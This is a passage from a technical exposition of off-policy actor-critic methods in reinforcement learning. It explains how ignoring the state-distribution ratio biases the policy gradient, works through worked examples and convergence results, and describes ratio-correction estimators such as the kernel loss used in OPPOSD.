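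Graves and colleagues describe the same failure in terms of state weights. At any given policy, the semi-gradient equals the exact gradient of some weighted sum of state values, with weights that one can solve for. In this example, the weights at the starting policy are 0.5 for $s_0$, −0.325 for $s_1$ and +0.325 for $s_2$. Because the weight on $s_1$ is negative, the update locally follows an objective that rewards lowering that state's value. Weighting the derivatives of the state values gives $0.5 \times 1.7 - 0.325 \times 2 - 0.325 \times 1 = -0.125$, as expected.

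### How skewed the data has to be

The result depends on how often the behaviour policy visits $s_1$. If it takes $a_0$ in $s_0$ with probability $b$, the shares of time in $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $0.5b$ and $0.5(1-b)$, and the semi-gradient in $p$ becomes

$$0.5b \times 2 - 0.5(1-b) \times 1 = 0.5\,(3b - 1)$$

This changes sign at $b = 1/3$. The behaviour policy's action probabilities in $s_1$ and $s_2$ make no difference, because the episode ends there and the action ratio corrects for them.

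The reward for $a_0$ in $s_1$ is twice the reward for $a_1$ in $s_2$, so $a_0$ is the better shared action whenever more than a third of the visits are to $s_1$. The on-policy derivative, $3u - 1$, is positive when this holds for the target policy's visits, and the semi-gradient, $3b - 1$, is positive when it holds for the behaviour policy's. The two have opposite signs exactly when $b$ and $u$ lie on opposite sides of 1/3. The derivative of the excursions objective is the average of $3b - 1$ and $3u - 1$, which is positive when $b + u$ exceeds 2/3.

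The example is not extreme with $b = 0.25$ and $u = 0.9$, since the behaviour policy reaches every state often and the largest state ratio is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. A uniformly random behaviour policy would have caused no trouble here, though it paralyses the agent in the example of Liu and colleagues. Whether the biased gradient fails therefore depends on the rewards and the state visits together, not just on how much exploration the data contains.

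The state ratio repairs the sum. The ratios are 3.6 for $s_1$ and 0.1/0.75 ≈ 0.133 for $s_2$, and

$$0.125 \times 3.6 \times 2 - 0.375 \times 0.133 \times 1 = 0.85$$

This has the right sign but is half the on-policy derivative of 1.7, because the weights here are shares of time and each episode has two steps.

### What the learning curves show

Imani and colleagues trained two actors on this problem from the same near-optimal start. Both used a softmax policy, which turns action scores into probabilities, and exact values in place of a learned critic. One followed the semi-gradient and the other the exact gradient of the excursions objective. The curves average 30 runs at a step size of 0.1.

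The actor with the exact gradient climbed to the best attainable value, while the actor with the semi-gradient lost value and moved towards $a_1$ in the aliased states. The standard errors were negligible and the outcome was similar at every step size tested, so neither noise nor poor tuning explains it. The result is more telling because the actor started near the optimum. An agent that gets stuck on the way to a good policy may have reached an ordinary local optimum, but this one already had a good policy and moved away from it.

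They also repeated the experiment with a critic that learned the values from the same off-policy data, and with an actor that started from equal probabilities. The curves, averaged over 10 runs, were noisier, but the semi-gradient still led to a poor policy. The main experiment uses a perfect critic to isolate the cause, but the failure does not depend on it.

### The same failure with continuous actions

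DPG, the deterministic method of Silver and colleagues, weights states the same way as Off-PAC. Imani and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which the action is a single real number $a$. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. From $s_0$, the agent moves to $s_2$ with probability $\sigma(a)$ and to $s_1$ otherwise. The reward is $2\sigma(-a)$ in $s_1$ and $\sigma(a)$ in $s_2$. Large negative actions thus correspond to $a_0$ and large positive ones to $a_1$. The behaviour policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.

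All actors started with zero weights, and so with an action of 0 in every state for the deterministic ones. Over 30 runs, DPG came to prefer positive actions everywhere, because the data contained more updates from $s_2$. A version of DPG with the exact emphatic weights moved to negative actions and overtook it. (An agent in an unknown environment cannot compute those weights exactly, so this comparison shows what the right weights would achieve and leaves open how to get them.)

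The threshold of 1/3 predicts this. Since $\sigma(-a) = 1 - \sigma(a)$, the rewards have the same form as before, with $\sigma(-a)$ in the role of $p$. Averaged over the normal distribution, $\sigma(-a)$ is about 0.30, so the behaviour policy reaches $s_1$ just under a third of the time. With a mean of 0.8 instead of 1, it would reach $s_1$ about 34% of the time and the semi-gradient would point the right way. A practitioner would not notice the difference between two such datasets, and the algorithm would not detect it.

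### A proof that the optimum is not a resting point

Learning curves cover only the starting points and step sizes tested, but Graves and colleagues later proved that in the three-state problem the semi-gradient never converges to a stationary point (where the true gradient is zero) of the excursions objective.

The best policy here takes $a_0$ with probability 1, which a softmax policy approaches only as its parameters go to infinity, so there is no finite optimum. For their proof, Graves and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness weighted by $\tau > 0$. The best policy then gives every action a nonzero probability and has finite parameters. They show that gradient ascent on this objective converges to a point where the gradient is zero, even with aliased states.

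Take any such point. The true gradient for the aliased states vanishes there, and subtracting a suitable multiple of it from the semi-gradient cancels all the entropy terms. What remains is proportional to

$$0.75\,(b - u)$$

The semi-gradient can therefore vanish at the same point only if the target policy behaves in $s_0$ exactly as the behaviour policy does, with $u = b = 0.25$. The last step is to show that a stationary point cannot have $u = 0.25$. If it did, the true gradient would have to be zero both in $s_0$ and in the aliased states, which requires

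$$\tau \ln 3 + 3p - 1 = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 0.25$$

As $\tau$ grows, $p$ falls in the first equation and rises in the second, so the two agree at only one value of $\tau$, which the proof excludes. The paper gives this value as about 0.2779, which does not satisfy the equations. The solution is $\tau = 0.25/\ln 3 \approx 0.2276$, with $p = 0.25$. The error does not affect the theorem, which needs only that there be one exception. The corrected value also helps explain the exception, because at that bonus the behaviour policy is itself a stationary point, and the semi-gradient and the true gradient point the same way when the target and behaviour policies coincide.

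For every other $\tau$, however small, an agent that starts at the regularised optimum would move away from it. The theorem concerns the excursions objective, but the argument also applies to the on-policy objective. The on-policy gradient in the aliased states also differs from the semi-gradient by a multiple of $b - u$, and setting $u = 0.25$ gives the same pair of equations.

### The exact gradient can also end badly

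An agent with the right state weights may still not find the best policy. In the three-state problem, the return from $s_0$ has the derivatives $3u - 1$ in $p$ and $3p - 1$ in $u$, so raising the probability of $a_0$ in either decision increases the return only if the probability in the other is above 1/3. If the policy starts with $p = u = 0.2$, both derivatives are −0.4, and the exact on-policy gradient leads the agent to choose $a_1$ everywhere. This policy is a local optimum because a small increase in either $p$ or $u$ lowers the return. Its return is 1, while the best policy has a return of 2.

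Batch training can easily begin from such a bad start, because it is natural to initialise the actor as a copy of the behaviour policy, as Liu and colleagues do. Here that means $p = u = 0.25$, where both derivatives are −0.25. Every state ratio is then 1, so correcting the state weights changes nothing and the agent moves towards the poorer policy either way. Convergence guarantees for corrected methods do not rule this out, because they ensure only that the method reaches a point where the gradient is zero, and the policy there may be poor.

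The biased gradient can even outperform the exact one. Suppose a uniformly random policy collected the data, so that $b = 0.5$, and the target policy starts at $p = u = 0.2$. The semi-gradient in $p$ is then +0.25 whatever the target policy does, so $p$ rises past 1/3. The semi-gradient in $u$ then turns positive as well, and the agent ends up taking $a_0$ everywhere for the full return of 2. The exact gradient fails from this start because the target policy seldom visits $s_1$, so learning how to act there gets little weight. The semi-gradient gives $s_1$ more weight because the random policy visited it half the time.

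## When the wrong state weighting does harm and when it does not

In both worked examples, the policy had to act the same way in two states with different best actions. If it could have acted differently in each state, the semi-gradient would have led to the best policy in both examples, even with the same wrong weights. Whether the bias matters therefore depends largely on how freely the policy can vary its actions between states.

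### When every state can have its own answer

With a tabular policy, the local gradient $g(s)$ affects only the parameters for $s$. If every state weight is positive, the weighted sum of these gradients is therefore zero only when every $g(s)$ is zero.

Graves and colleagues state the general result that if $g(s) = 0$ in every state for some value of $\theta$, that value is a stationary point under any state weighting. They call this property the strong growth condition, a term from optimisation theory for when the gradient at the solution is zero for every training example, not just on average. For example, a curve that passes through every data point is still a perfect fit if the points are reweighted, but the best-fitting straight line through a curved cloud of points shifts.

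This guarantees that a policy with nothing left to improve is a stationary point, but not that training will reach one. If the policy shares parameters across states, training can also stop where the local gradients are nonzero but cancel. And $g(s)$ is close to zero wherever a softmax policy gives nearly all its probability to the wrong action, because the update to each action's parameter is proportional to that action's probability.

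### States with little or no data

The weights also have to be positive. Suppose the policy in the two-room example can tell the rooms apart, but the behaviour policy $\mu$ always goes left. Room B then has zero weight, so its parameter never changes. The agent keeps pressing up half the time in B, so going right is worth 0.9 instead of the 1.8 it could be worth.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, worked out exactly how much weight is enough. They consider finite problems with exact action values and a tabular policy, and allow any sequence of state weights $d_t(s)$ with step sizes $\eta_t$. They prove that the values of the policy never fall from one update to the next. The values reach the optimum, whatever the rewards, if and only if

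$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \eta_t\, d_t(s) = \infty \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The target policy $\pi$ does not appear in this condition, so weights from another policy are as good as its own, provided that every state's total weight is infinite. The exact on-policy gradient can violate the condition, because a policy that stops visiting a state is no longer updated there.

In a chain of states built by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, the agent can quit in any state for a modest reward or move on for nothing, and reaching the end gives a reward of 1. The reward for quitting is $\beta$ times the discounted value, from the first state, of walking the whole chain. Take ten states, $\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5. In the first four states quitting has the higher value, because an agent that moves on will probably quit soon anyway and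 get the same reward later. The exact gradient therefore makes quitting more likely there, which reduces visits to the later states where the agent would have learned to carry on.

In their experiments with exact values, on-policy updates could not solve a chain of 15 states even with $\beta = 0.1$. With half the weight spread evenly over all states, the agent quickly solved a chain of 25 states with $\beta = 0.95$. In randomly generated problems, where any policy reaches every state, weighting all states equally slowed training. They recommend mixing the two weightings.

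The wrong weighting can also slow learning, even when the total weight on each state is infinite. If a state's weight falls as $1/t$, its sum is infinite but takes more than 12,000 updates to reach 10, while a constant weight of 0.1 takes 100. Laroche and Tachet des Combes found that a shrinking share of off-policy updates met their condition but did not always solve hard chains in a reasonable time, so they advise keeping the share constant.

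In a fixed dataset, each state's weight stays constant during training, so every state in the log passes the test. But the bound Laroche and Tachet des Combes give for softmax policies shrinks in inverse proportion to the accumulated weight of the state that most limits learning. A state that makes up 0.01% of the log needs about 100 times as many updates as one that makes up 1%. An agent that stops after a fixed number of updates may have learned a good policy in common states but barely changed its policy in rare ones, some of which the improved policy may visit often.

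### When a trade-off goes the wrong way

With shared parameters, the weights can change the destination as well as the speed. Graves and colleagues explain that a policy too limited to do its best everywhere has to accept lower values in some states for the sake of others, and the weights decide which. For this to harm the final policy, three things must hold:

- The policy cannot satisfy every state at once.
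- The local gradients of some states pull against those of others.
- The weights are wrong by enough, and in the right direction, to change which side wins.

It is possible to say how much is enough. Let $\theta$ be a single number, and let $U$ and $D$ be the total upward and downward pulls on it, weighted by the target policy's own visits, with $U$ larger than $D$. Using the log's weights divides the contribution of each state by its state ratio $w(s)$. If all the ratios lie between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$, this can shrink $U/D$ by a factor of at most $w_{\max}/w_{\min}$. The semi-gradient therefore has the right sign whenever

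$$\frac{U}{D} > \frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}}$$

The same argument applies to a policy with many parameters if each $g(s)$ is replaced by its component along the true gradient. If the inequality holds, a small enough step along the semi-gradient still increases the return.

In the two-room example with aliased rooms, the pulls are 0.72 and 0.36, so $U/D = 2$.

| How often $\mu$ goes left | $w(A)$ | $w(B)$ | $w_{\max}/w_{\min}$ | Semi-gradient |
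|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.45 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 0.5 | 2.67 | −0.18 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.67 | 1.71 | +0.09 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 4 | 4.75 | +0.77 |

The last row has the largest mismatch in the table, but it does no harm because the log has too many visits to A, the room that should win anyway. So the inequality is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The inequality also shows why the bias is most dangerous when a decision is close. If one side of a trade-off outweighs the other a hundredfold, even a badly skewed log leads to the right decision.

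### How large the bias can be

An agent cannot usually compute $U$ and $D$, so it would be useful to bound the bias using something easier to measure. Scale both state distributions to add up to 1. The bias is then a sum of terms $(d^\mu(s) - d^\pi(s))\,g(s)$, and its length is at most

$$\max_s \|g(s)\| \times \sum_s \left| d^\mu(s) - d^\pi(s) \right|$$

A lemma in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds the sum by the average difference between the two policies. The difference in one state is the total variation distance, which is half the sum over actions of $|\pi(a|s) - \mu(a|s)|$. A distance of 0.01 means that the policies can be made to agree on 99 decisions out of 100. The bound is

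$$\sum_s \left| d^\pi(s) - d^\mu(s) \right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average distance over the states in the log}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 198, so an average distance of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.98. The sum can never exceed 2, the value it takes when the two policies have no states in common, so the bound is almost useless for policies that differ in one decision in a hundred. The bound guarantees a sum below 0.1 only if the policies differ in fewer than about one decision in 2,000.

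The factor is large because differences accumulate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ an agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and one different action early on can change all the states that follow. Suppose $\mu$ always stays on a path, while $\pi$ steps off it with probability 0.01 at each step and can never return. The weight of the path under $\pi$ is only about 0.50, and the sum is about 0.995. So policies that are nearly identical in every state can spend half their weighted time in different places. If the agent could return to the path on the next step, the sum would be about 0.02. The bound is the same in both cases, and the action probabilities alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

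### Why TRPO and PPO take small steps

On-policy algorithms face a small version of this problem at every update, because the data come from the policy before the update. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2015, deals with it by limiting how much each update can change the policy.

The argument begins with the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the policy's average value in that state. The exact improvement from an old policy to a new one is the average advantage of the new policy's actions, weighted by the states that the *new* policy visits. The agent has data only from the old policy's states, so it maximises the improvement measured there. *Muesli* (2021) includes a derivation of the resulting guarantee:

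$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \ge \text{measured improvement} - \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. The penalty is the product of an upper bound on the difference between the state distributions, $2\alpha\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, an upper bound on what the new policy can gain or lose per state, $2\alpha\epsilon$, and the approximate number of steps in an episode, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

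Because $\alpha$ appears twice in the penalty, the penalty grows with the square of the step, while the measured improvement grows in proportion to the step. A small enough step in a good direction therefore always helps, but the step has to be very small. The measured improvement is at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds the penalty only if $\alpha$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is about 0.005, or one changed decision in 200.

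*Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) restates a refinement from the 2017 paper, which replaces the largest distance with the average distance over the old policy's states. An agent can estimate that average from its data, but the factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ remains. In practice, TRPO replaces the penalty with a chosen cap on the average divergence between the two policies, which allows larger steps than the theory supports. PPO uses a simpler method, clipping the action ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the agent gains nothing by moving a probability further in one round.

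Both algorithms then throw the data away and run the new policy, which resets the mismatch to zero. This reset matters as much as the small steps. An agent that learns from a fixed batch cannot reset the mismatch. Its mismatch depends on how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and a hundred steps of 0.0025 can add up to 0.25.

### Convergence without the correction

Even so, some algorithms provably find the best policy with the wrong state weights. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2021) studies one without assuming exact values. The agent learns its critic from samples, updates one state and action at a time, and corrects for off-policy data with the action ratio alone. To keep the policy from settling on a bad action too early, the algorithm adds a penalty for moving away from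 uniformly random behaviour. The critic learns fastest, the actor learns more slowly, and the penalty fades more slowly still.

One convergence result covers finite problems with a tabular softmax policy. The behaviour policy must always give every action some probability and keep returning to every state. It may change as the agent learns, but only smoothly. The result needs no assumption about the start states. After $t$ steps, a policy picked at random from the second half of training is within order $t^{-\kappa}$ of the best return, with a probability that approaches 1 at a rate of about $t^{-(1/4 - 2\kappa)}$, for any chosen $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/8.

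This was the first such guarantee for an uncorrected off-policy actor-critic, but the rate is very slow. With $\kappa = 1/16$, halving the guaranteed gap takes $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a partial justification for ignoring the state ratio, as practitioners usually do in large experiments. The theorem does not cover batch training, because the agent needs an endless stream of new samples to make its critic accurate.

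Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues (2024) compare the excursions objective with the on-policy objective directly in *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* They assume finitely many states and a target policy that can reach any state from any other and does not visit states in a fixed cycle. The policy's long-run behaviour then does not depend on where it starts. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, long-run rewards dominate both objectives, so the two objectives and their gradients, scaled by $1-\gamma$, converge to the same values.

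They also bound the gap between the gradients at a given $\gamma$. The bound is proportional to the distance between the behaviour policy's state distribution and the start states, and to the number of states raised to the power 1.5, which is a million for a problem with 10,000 states. One version also contains $(1-\gamma)T$, where $T$ is the first step at which the distribution of states stops changing. By this definition, $T$ is infinite for most problems, because the distribution gets ever closer to its limit without reaching it. The result for $\gamma$ approaching 1 does not depend on this definition, but the bound is better read as a rough guide, with $T$ as the time after which the distribution changes little.

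Mambelli and colleagues then tested how much the gap matters on three simulated robots, using each objective to rank a set of finished policies. The excursions objective ranked a walking robot's policies well at every $\gamma$ they tried. For a hopping robot, it ordered 80% of policy pairs correctly only when $\gamma$ was at least 0.95, and below 0.87 it did worse than random guessing. For a reaching arm, its ranking also fell to chance as $\gamma$ decreased.

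This is reassuring about the objective for tasks that never end and have a high $\gamma$, but much less so for tasks that end. An agent that has finished an episode never returns to the earlier states, so the start always matters. In the two-room example, the excursions objective and the on-policy objective have derivatives of opposite sign both at $\gamma = 0.9$ (−0.09 and 0.36) and at $\gamma = 1$ (−0.1 and 0.4).

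The result also applies to the exact gradient of the excursions objective, not the semi-gradient that most algorithms follow. Raising $\gamma$ does not correct the semi-gradient, because the term the semi-gradient omits grows with $\gamma$.

### The related error of ignoring the discount

On-policy methods that leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ weight states by undiscounted rather than discounted visits. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, proved that a tabular policy trained this way still reaches the best return with any constant step size. They assume exact expected updates, a nonzero chance of starting in every state, and either episodes that always end or an endless task that keeps revisiting every state. They proved the result by checking the condition of Laroche and Tachet des Combes.

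Wang and colleagues also calculated how fast the error shrinks. If each state has a single best action, the remaining error of a softmax policy after $t$ steps is close to $C/t$, and they give $C$ exactly for both weightings. At the same step size,

$$\frac{C_{\text{plain}}}{C_{\text{discounted}}} = \frac{1}{\text{number of states}} \sum_s \frac{\text{discounted share of } s}{\text{plain share of } s}$$

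where the shares are those of the best policy. Suppose there are two states, with discounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and plain shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio is about 0.92, so the biased update has the smaller error in the end. If the two sets of shares are swapped, the ratio is about 1.38 and the biased update is slower.

The proof requires only that the state weights settle at positive values, so the formula also applies to data from a fixed behaviour policy. The plain shares then become each state's share of the log, and each term in the sum becomes the state ratio $w(s)$ of the best policy. If nine of ten states have ratios near 1 and the other has a ratio of 1,000, the average ratio is about 100. After the same number of updates, the remaining error is then about 100 times as large as with the correct weights, although both methods eventually find the best policy.

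For policies with shared parameters, Wang and colleagues bound the gap between the plain and discounted distributions by $1-\gamma$ times a constant that depends on how long episodes last. If at most half of all episodes are still running after 100 steps, the bound is $400(1-\gamma)$. This is 4 when $\gamma = 0.99$, which is too large to be useful, but 0.4 when $\gamma = 0.999$. The error in the gradient also shrinks at least in proportion to $1-\gamma$. With smooth objectives and small enough steps, the biased updates keep returning to points where the squared length of the true gradient is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^2$. The policies at these points may still be poor, but no one has proved as much about the semi-gradient with shared parameters.

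By contrast, the bound on the error from using another policy's states contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. So the fact that PPO users routinely leave out the discount without harm is poor evidence that agents can safely leave out the state ratio.

### Do large networks make the bias unimportant?

Modern policies are neural networks with many parameters, so perhaps they are close enough to tabular policies that the state weighting does not matter. Laroche and Tachet des Combes conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid the worst case of state aliasing. Graves and colleagues suggest that the strong growth condition may partly explain why Off-PAC often works well, especially with large networks.

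The main evidence that the wrong state weighting can be harmless is the success of methods that don't correct it. Zhang and colleagues list several large-scale examples, including the agent that mastered StarCraft II. But these agents kept collecting data as they learned, which kept the logged data close to what the current policy would produce. Their success could come from the size of the networks or from the fresh data, and these results are not enough to tell which.

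The experiments in these papers do not settle when the wrong state weighting does harm. Laroche and Tachet des Combes trained neural networks to find a goal in a 15-by-15 grid of four rooms, using one policy to explore and another to exploit what the agent had learned. Their agent reached the maximum score and beat two standard methods. They see this as support for their conjecture, but the exploring policy kept supplying data from all over a small grid. Wang and colleagues trained networks on two grid worlds and a simulated two-link pendulum, and found that ignoring the discount often did no harm and sometimes sped up learning. Their data came from the current policy, so their experiments test only the error from ignoring the discount.

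The state weighting can still matter with a large network. No network, whatever its size, can tell apart two situations that produce identical inputs, as when a patient's record lacks the one measurement that would separate two conditions. A network that can represent the best action in every state may also not have learned it yet. Until training has driven every local gradient to zero, the states with the most weight have the most influence on the shared parameters, and few agents train for that long.

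A larger network also does not help in states that are missing from the log. The network extrapolates its behaviour there from other states, and the strong growth condition does not help because the data contain no gradient for the missing states to drive to zero. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge this, since they argue that networks cope with a shift in the data as long as the training data cover the states that matter.

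The conjecture is plausible for a large network with full information, broad data and long training. A direct test would hold the dataset and critic fixed, increase the size of the policy network, and check whether the corrected and uncorrected gradients lead to equally good policies. None of these papers reports such a test.

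## Correcting the gradient with an estimated ratio of state distributions

To remove the bias, an agent has to include the state ratio $w(s)$ that Off-PAC leaves out. It can get this ratio either by multiplying the action ratios along each logged path or by solving for $w$ directly.

### What the exact product costs

The product of the action ratios gives an unbiased gradient, but its variance grows exponentially with the length of the path. Suppose the steps are independent and each ratio has a second moment (the average of its square) of 1.1. The product of 200 ratios then has a mean of 1 but a second moment of $1.1^{200}$, or about $1.9 \times 10^8$. An agent would need about 190 million episodes before the standard deviation of the average product fell to 1, its mean.

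A mild mismatch between the two policies can produce a second moment of 1.1, as an example from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) shows. (This group, led by Qiang Liu, is separate from Yao Liu's group, which built the example with a zero gradient.) An agent steps clockwise or counterclockwise around a circle with an odd number of states. If the behaviour policy goes clockwise with probability 0.578 and the target policy with probability 0.422, the second moment per step is 1.1. A typical episode of 200 steps then gets a weight of about 0.00005, and a few very rare episodes with huge weights bring the average up to 1.

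Yet no state correction is needed here, because by symmetry both policies spend equal time in every state, so $w(s) = 1$ everywhere. The product varies because it depends on the whole path, but the gradient depends only on the product's average for the current state and action, which is $w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$. Replacing the product with this average keeps the expectation the same and removes the noise from the path.

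The same product of ratios appears in PPO, between the policy that collected a round of data and the policy being updated. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls it the prefix ratio and evaluates several compromises between no correction and the full product. One corrects for only the last few steps, and another caps the correction. These compromises reduce the variance but bring back some of the bias.

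### A balance condition for the state ratio

To solve for $w$ directly, Liu, Tang and colleagues start from the fact that visits to a state have to come from somewhere. Scale the state distributions to add up to 1, which leaves $w$ unchanged, and let $p_0$ be the distribution of start states. Then

$$d^\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

The first term counts episodes that start in $s'$, and the second counts arrivals from other states, discounted by one step. Now substitute $d^\pi(s) = w(s)\,d^\mu(s)$ and $\pi(a|s) = \rho(s,a)\,\mu(a|s)$:

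$$w(s')\,d^\mu(s') = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d^\mu(s)\,\mu(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)\; w(s)\,\rho(s,a)$$

The product $d^\mu(s)\,\mu(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$ is the share of logged transitions that go from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. The agent can find this share by counting, so it does not have to know the transition probabilities, and the only unknown left is $w$.

A small chain shows the condition at work. An endless task has two states, X and Y, and starts in X. In either state the agent chooses which of the two to visit next. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time. The target policy goes to Y with probability 0.6 from X and 0.85 from Y. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the behaviour policy's visits are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, and the log looks like this:

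| Transition | Share of the log | Action ratio |
|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| X to Y | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Y to X | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Y to Y | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The condition gives one equation for each state:

$$0.6\,w(X) = 0.2 + 0.8\,\left[\,0.3 \times 0.8\,w(X) + 0.2 \times 0.3\,w(Y)\,\right]$$

$$0.4\,w(Y) = 0.8\,\left[\,0.3 \times 1.2\,w(X) + 0.2 \times 1.7\,w(Y)\,\right]$$

The second equation simplifies to $w(Y) = 2.25\,w(X)$, and the first then gives $w(X) = 2/3$ and $w(Y) = 3/2$. The target policy therefore makes 0.4 of its visits to X and 0.6 to Y. The calculation needed only four transitions, even though infinitely many paths lead into each state and each path has its own product of ratios.

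### Test functions and the kernel

With two states the agent can write out every equation. In a large or continuous state space, a given $s'$ may appear in the log only once, so there are no other arrivals to average over. Liu, Tang and colleagues pool the equations instead. They multiply the condition at each $s'$ by the value of a test function $f(s')$ and add up the results. With infinite data, their loss is equivalent to

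$$L(w,f) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_0}[f(s)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\,f(s')\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,w(s)\,f(s)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ averages over logged transitions. They prove that if the behaviour policy visits every state, $w$ is the true ratio exactly when $L(w,f) = 0$ for every $f$.

One test function is not enough to determine $w$. With $f = 1$, the condition in the chain becomes $0.6\,w(X) + 0.4\,w(Y) = 1$. The correct ratios satisfy it, but so does $w = 1$, the value that Off-PAC uses. The agent therefore searches for the $w$ that minimizes the largest violation over a class of test functions. If a neural network represents the class, the agent must train two networks against each other, which can be hard.

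Choosing the class well removes the need for the second network. Liu, Tang and colleagues use the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of smooth functions defined by a similarity measure $k(s,\bar{s})$ between states. In the undiscounted case the violation depends on the residual $\Delta = w(s)\,\rho(s,a) - w(s')$, the difference between the weight arriving at $s'$ and the weight assigned to it. Because $L$ is linear in $f$, the worst test function in the ball has a closed form, and the largest squared violation is

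$$\max_f L(w,f)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\Delta\,\bar{\Delta}\;k(s',\bar{s}')\,\right]$$

where $\Delta$ and $\bar\Delta$ are the residuals of two independent logged transitions that end in $s'$ and $\bar{s}'$. Pairs that land close together count most. If the residuals in a neighbourhood are mostly positive, their products are positive and the loss is high. If they cancel, the loss is near zero. The kernel in effect treats arrivals at similar states as arrivals at the same state, and so supplies the missing repetitions. Its width matters, since too wide a kernel blurs states that have different ratios.

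Setting $w = 0$ everywhere would make every residual zero, so the method divides $w$ by its batch average. With discounting, it also adds an artificial transition into each start state $s_0$, with residual $1 - w(s_0)$, and samples later steps less often.

The estimated ratio $w$ also does not have to be exact, because some errors in it do not affect the estimated value of the policy. Liu, Tang and colleagues prove that $L(w, V^\pi)$ equals the error in that estimated value. If the class contains the value function and its negative, a small worst violation therefore guarantees a small error in the value.

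The estimator was tested on policy evaluation, which means predicting the reward of a fixed policy. In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states and no discounting, it was almost as accurate as running the target policy. With discounting, longer episodes made it more accurate but made the importance-sampling estimates worse. The two policies in the behaviour mixture came from the same Q-learning run, only 50 iterations apart, so the test probably involved a fairly modest mismatch.

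### OPPOSD step by step

Yao Liu and colleagues use this estimator in OPPOSD, an actor-critic algorithm for fixed batches of data. It has three neural networks, one each for the policy, the critic and the state ratio.

1. **Warm start.** The actor learns to imitate the logged actions. The critic learns the value of the behaviour policy, and the third network fits $w$ for the imitating actor. Perfect imitation would make $w$ equal to 1 everywhere, but the algorithm estimates it anyway because the imitation is imperfect.
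2. **Ratio updates.** Before each change to the policy, the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the kernel loss for the current policy. The experiments used 50. The network's last layer can output only positive numbers, as a ratio requires.
3. **Critic updates.** Several steps (10 in the experiments) move the critic towards a target made of the observed reward and the critic's own estimate for the next state, weighted by the action ratio.
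4. **Actor update.** The algorithm samples logged steps with probability proportional to $\gamma^t$ and moves $\theta$ along the average of

$$\frac{w(s)}{\bar{w}}\;\rho(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\;\hat{Q}(s,a)$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$ over the sampled states and $\hat{Q}$ is the critic's target. (The published pseudocode subtracts this step, but an agent that maximises reward has to add it.)

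The algorithm then returns to the second stage. The actor update differs from Off-PAC's only by the factor $w(s)/\bar{w}$. The ratio network keeps its weights between rounds, so it only has to follow small changes in the policy, but it can fall behind if the actor changes too fast. OPPOSD found better policies than Off-PAC in simulated pole balancing and HIV treatment.

### States and actions that the log lacks

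The state ratio is undefined where $d^\mu(s) = 0$. Liu and colleagues assume only that the behaviour policy covers the states and actions of at least one optimal policy. This is weaker than assuming that the log covers every state that any policy might visit during training, which is false for most real logs.

They make this weaker assumption sufficient by changing the decision process. In the augmented process, any state-action pair outside the behaviour policy's reach leads to an artificial absorbing state, in which the agent stays forever with zero reward. Everything else is as before. Since they assume that rewards are never negative, ending in the absorbing state can only lose reward, so no policy earns more in the augmented process than in the real one. The covered optimal policy never triggers the change and earns the same in both. It therefore remains optimal:

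$$J_{\text{aug}}(\pi) \le J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) = J_{\text{aug}}(\pi^*)$$

Missing state-action pairs have an action value of exactly zero in the augmented process, so they drop out of the gradient and the agent does not need a ratio for them.

Suppose that in the two-room example the policy can tell the rooms apart and the behaviour policy always goes left. In the augmented process, going right has value zero, so the agent learns to go left and press up. Its return of 0.9 is the best that the log can support. The optimal policy is to go right and press down, for a return of 1.8, but the assumption fails because the log covers no optimal policy.

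The construction depends on the sign of the rewards. If every step has a reward of −1, the absorbing state has the highest value in the process, and the agent would learn to seek out whatever is missing from the log. The construction also fails without discounting, because a policy with any chance of reaching the absorbing state eventually ends up there and has a long-run average reward of zero.

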